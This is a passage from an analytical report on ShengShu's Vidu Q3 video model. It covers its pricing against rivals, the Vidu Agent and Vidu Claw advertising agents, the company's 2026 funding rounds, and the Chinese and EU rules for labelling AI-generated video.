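By October, MiniMax H3 and FLUX 3 Max led the image-to-video ranking and cost less than Q3. The comparison isn't quite fair because Artificial Analysis tested MiniMax H3 at 768p and FLUX 3 Max at 720p. But even at 720p, Q3 costs $7.50 a minute on Cloudflare, nearly three times the price of FLUX 3 Max.

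A more expensive model can cost less per finished minute if more of its output is usable. Seedance 2.0 cost 3.1 times as much as Q3 in October. If a quarter of Q3's output is usable, more than 78% of Seedance's must be usable for it to cost less per finished minute. That rate is hard to reach, so Q3 could make sense even for a studio that prefers Seedance's clips. A cheaper rival would need a much lower usable share to beat Q3.

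Novita AI offers a lower off-peak rate for Q3 to customers who can wait up to 48 hours for delivery. That would suit an advertiser who needs 200 versions of a finished idea, but not a director who has to see one take before asking for the next.

Q3's successor may also undercut it on price. Atlas Cloud's *Kling 4.0 is live on Atlas Cloud* (2026) advertises Vidu Q4 Preview at $0.04 a second, or $2.40 a minute. It does not give the resolution, so the saving at 1080p could be smaller.

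### Vidu Agent and Vidu Claw

ShengShu's two agents are meant to reduce the work of making videos with the model. The first, Vidu Agent, plans and assembles short videos from a user's images. Version 1.0 mostly added ways to revise them, such as editing by storyboard (a shot-by-shot plan of the video). This is sensible because a client who dislikes one shot doesn't want the whole video remade. On 4 February, Vidu also added a one-click function for general films to its developer service.

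Vidu Claw, which followed on 12 May, takes on more of an advertiser's work. ShengShu Technology (2026) calls it an "AI CMO", after the chief marketing officer of a company. It runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, and uses Q3 to generate the video. In ShengShu's example, the user asks for a short advertisement for a running shoe, aimed at young women on Instagram. Vidu Claw then works through these stages:

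1. It looks at trends and develops a concept.
2. It writes a script and a storyboard.
3. It generates the pictures, video, voiceover and music, and puts them together.
4. After publication, it can track how the advertisement performs.

Most services sell credits, which customers use up on failed clips as well as good ones. Vidu Claw's subscription, Video Plan, charges for finished advertisements instead, so $u$ in the formula above no longer affects the customer's price. If only one take in ten is usable, ShengShu pays for the other nine, which gives it a direct reason to improve the rate.

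The value of this deal depends on who decides when an advertisement is finished. If a shoe in the advertisement has the wrong sole, for example, the customer will want another version, and ShengShu will want to limit free revisions. The launch announcement doesn't include a price or a revision policy.

ShengShu also says that Vidu Claw cuts the total cost of an advertising video to about 1% of traditional production. At that rate, a $10,000 advertisement would cost $100. If one take in four is usable, a 30-second advertisement needs two minutes of generated video, which cost $19.20 at the June price. The remaining $80 or so would pay for less than three hours of editing at $30 an hour. The 1% figure is therefore plausible for a simple social media advertisement that needs little review, but much less plausible for one that a brand's lawyers and product team have to approve.

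ShengShu also claims that Q3 cuts the cost of a one-hour production by up to $1,450, or about $24 a minute, but doesn't say what it compared Q3 with. On the June price list, the largest saving from choosing Q3 Pro was $20.40 a minute, or $1,224 an hour, compared with Sora 2 Pro. ShengShu may have used a cheaper mode of Q3 or included the cost of failed clips.

### The money that followed

Investors put about 6 billion yuan, or nearly $900 million, into ShengShu in the six months after the January announcement:

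| Date | Amount | Leading investors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Over 600 million yuan | Zhongguancun Science City and LINK-X Capital |
| 10 April 2026 | About 2 billion yuan ($293 million) | Alibaba Cloud |
| 6 July 2026 | $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) | Not named |

The April round may have been slightly smaller than ShengShu's English announcement suggests. *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser* (Dou, 2026) and Chinese reports put it at "nearly" 2 billion yuan. The round valued the company at more than $2 billion, according to 钟. The July figures come from *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* (刘, 2026).

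Only the February funding round was mainly about making videos. One investor, the software company Wondershare, put in tens of millions of yuan and planned to use Vidu for AI comic dramas, a kind of short animated series. This is a better sign for production use than a purely financial investment, because Wondershare has to build products with the model.

By April, ShengShu was raising money for a "general world model", which Reuters describes as a system that processes sensory information to simulate human perception and interaction. Reuters adds that ShengShu gave no date for a commercial version. The company wants one underlying model to support both Vidu, which generates video, and Motubrain, which controls robots. Investors in the later rounds may therefore have been investing in robots as much as in short dramas.

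Four days after the April round, ShengShu and Alibaba Cloud, one of its investors, announced a partnership that covers data storage, model training and faster generation. ShengShu will probably spend some of Alibaba's money on Alibaba's computing services.

In August, 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) reported that ShengShu was considering a Hong Kong stock market listing, possibly in 2027, to raise more than $500 million. ShengShu and its two banks declined to comment. The company had already converted to a joint-stock company on 30 March, a legal step that makes a listing possible. PixVerse and Kling are also moving towards Hong Kong listings, according to 钟.

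A Hong Kong listing would help show how widely Vidu is used. The prospectus would have to include audited accounts, and it would normally show how much the company depends on its largest customers. Investors could then see whether a few apps like PhotoGrid account for most of Vidu's revenue.

### Labels on realistic clips

A studio that publishes Q3's clips may also have to tell viewers that they are AI-generated. Disclosure matters more with native audio, because a clip of a realistic person is easier to mistake for a real recording when the person speaks.

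China's rules are the more detailed. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label:

- A visible label, which tells viewers that AI made the content. In a video, it has to appear on the opening picture and near the player. The accompanying national standard asks for text at least 5% as high as the shorter side of the picture, shown for at least two seconds. On a 1080p clip, that means letters 54 pixels high.
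- A hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture and sound. It records that the content is synthetic, which service made it and a reference number.

The service may supply a file without the visible label if a user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The service must keep a record of the transaction for at least six months. This exception doesn't cover the hidden label. The exception suits the baker drama because the studio can't have a notice at the start of every shot. The studio edits the clips and labels the finished episode when it publishes.

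Video platforms have to check a file's metadata for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. Otherwise, they rely on the uploader's declaration or on signs of AI they detect. Editing software can easily drop the metadata when it exports a new file, so the studio's declaration may be the only evidence a platform has.

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a video generator has to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Whoever uses the generator has to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For an obviously fictional or artistic work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

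If Q3 generates the baker's face from scratch, the drama may not contain a deepfake. If the studio uses a real actor's photograph, a line in the credits might be enough disclosure. An advertisement in which the same actor appears to recommend a running shoe would need a clear disclosure.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market by that date until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Q3 came out in January, so it qualified for this extension, which has now ended. The extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes. Both duties can apply to companies outside the EU, including ShengShu, if they offer the system there.

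Whether a Q3 clip carries a visible label can depend on one setting. In February 2026, Novita AI's interface for Q3 had a watermark switch that was off by default. Customers who turned it on could supply a watermark image and choose which corner it appeared in. Cloudflare's interface has no watermark setting.

A watermark of this kind may not label the clip as AI-generated, since the studio can upload its own logo, which shows only who made the clip. Under the Chinese measures, users are supposed to get an unmarked file only if they request one, but Novita AI's customers get one by default. This may not be a breach, because the measures are aimed at services for the public in China and probably don't cover an international reseller that serves programmers. A programmer who builds a Chinese app on Q3 would have to add the label in the app.

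The switch also doesn't show whether Q3 files carry hidden labels. ShengShu may add one to every file regardless of the customer's choice, which would meet the more important part of both sets of rules. Anyone with a Q3 clip could check its metadata for a label, but an invisible watermark in the picture or sound would be harder to find without ShengShu's help.

ByteDance has been more explicit about Seedance 2.0. In its editing app CapCut, the model adds an invisible watermark and rejects starting images that contain real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Cloudflare's interface for Q3 accepts any starting image and has no field for confirming that the person in it agreed, though ShengShu could still screen the image after it arrives. ByteDance's rule would block the studio from using the baker's photograph, even though she may well have given permission. But for someone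 whose face a stranger has copied from the internet, the rule is more useful than a label, which can only identify the clip as synthetic after it has been made.
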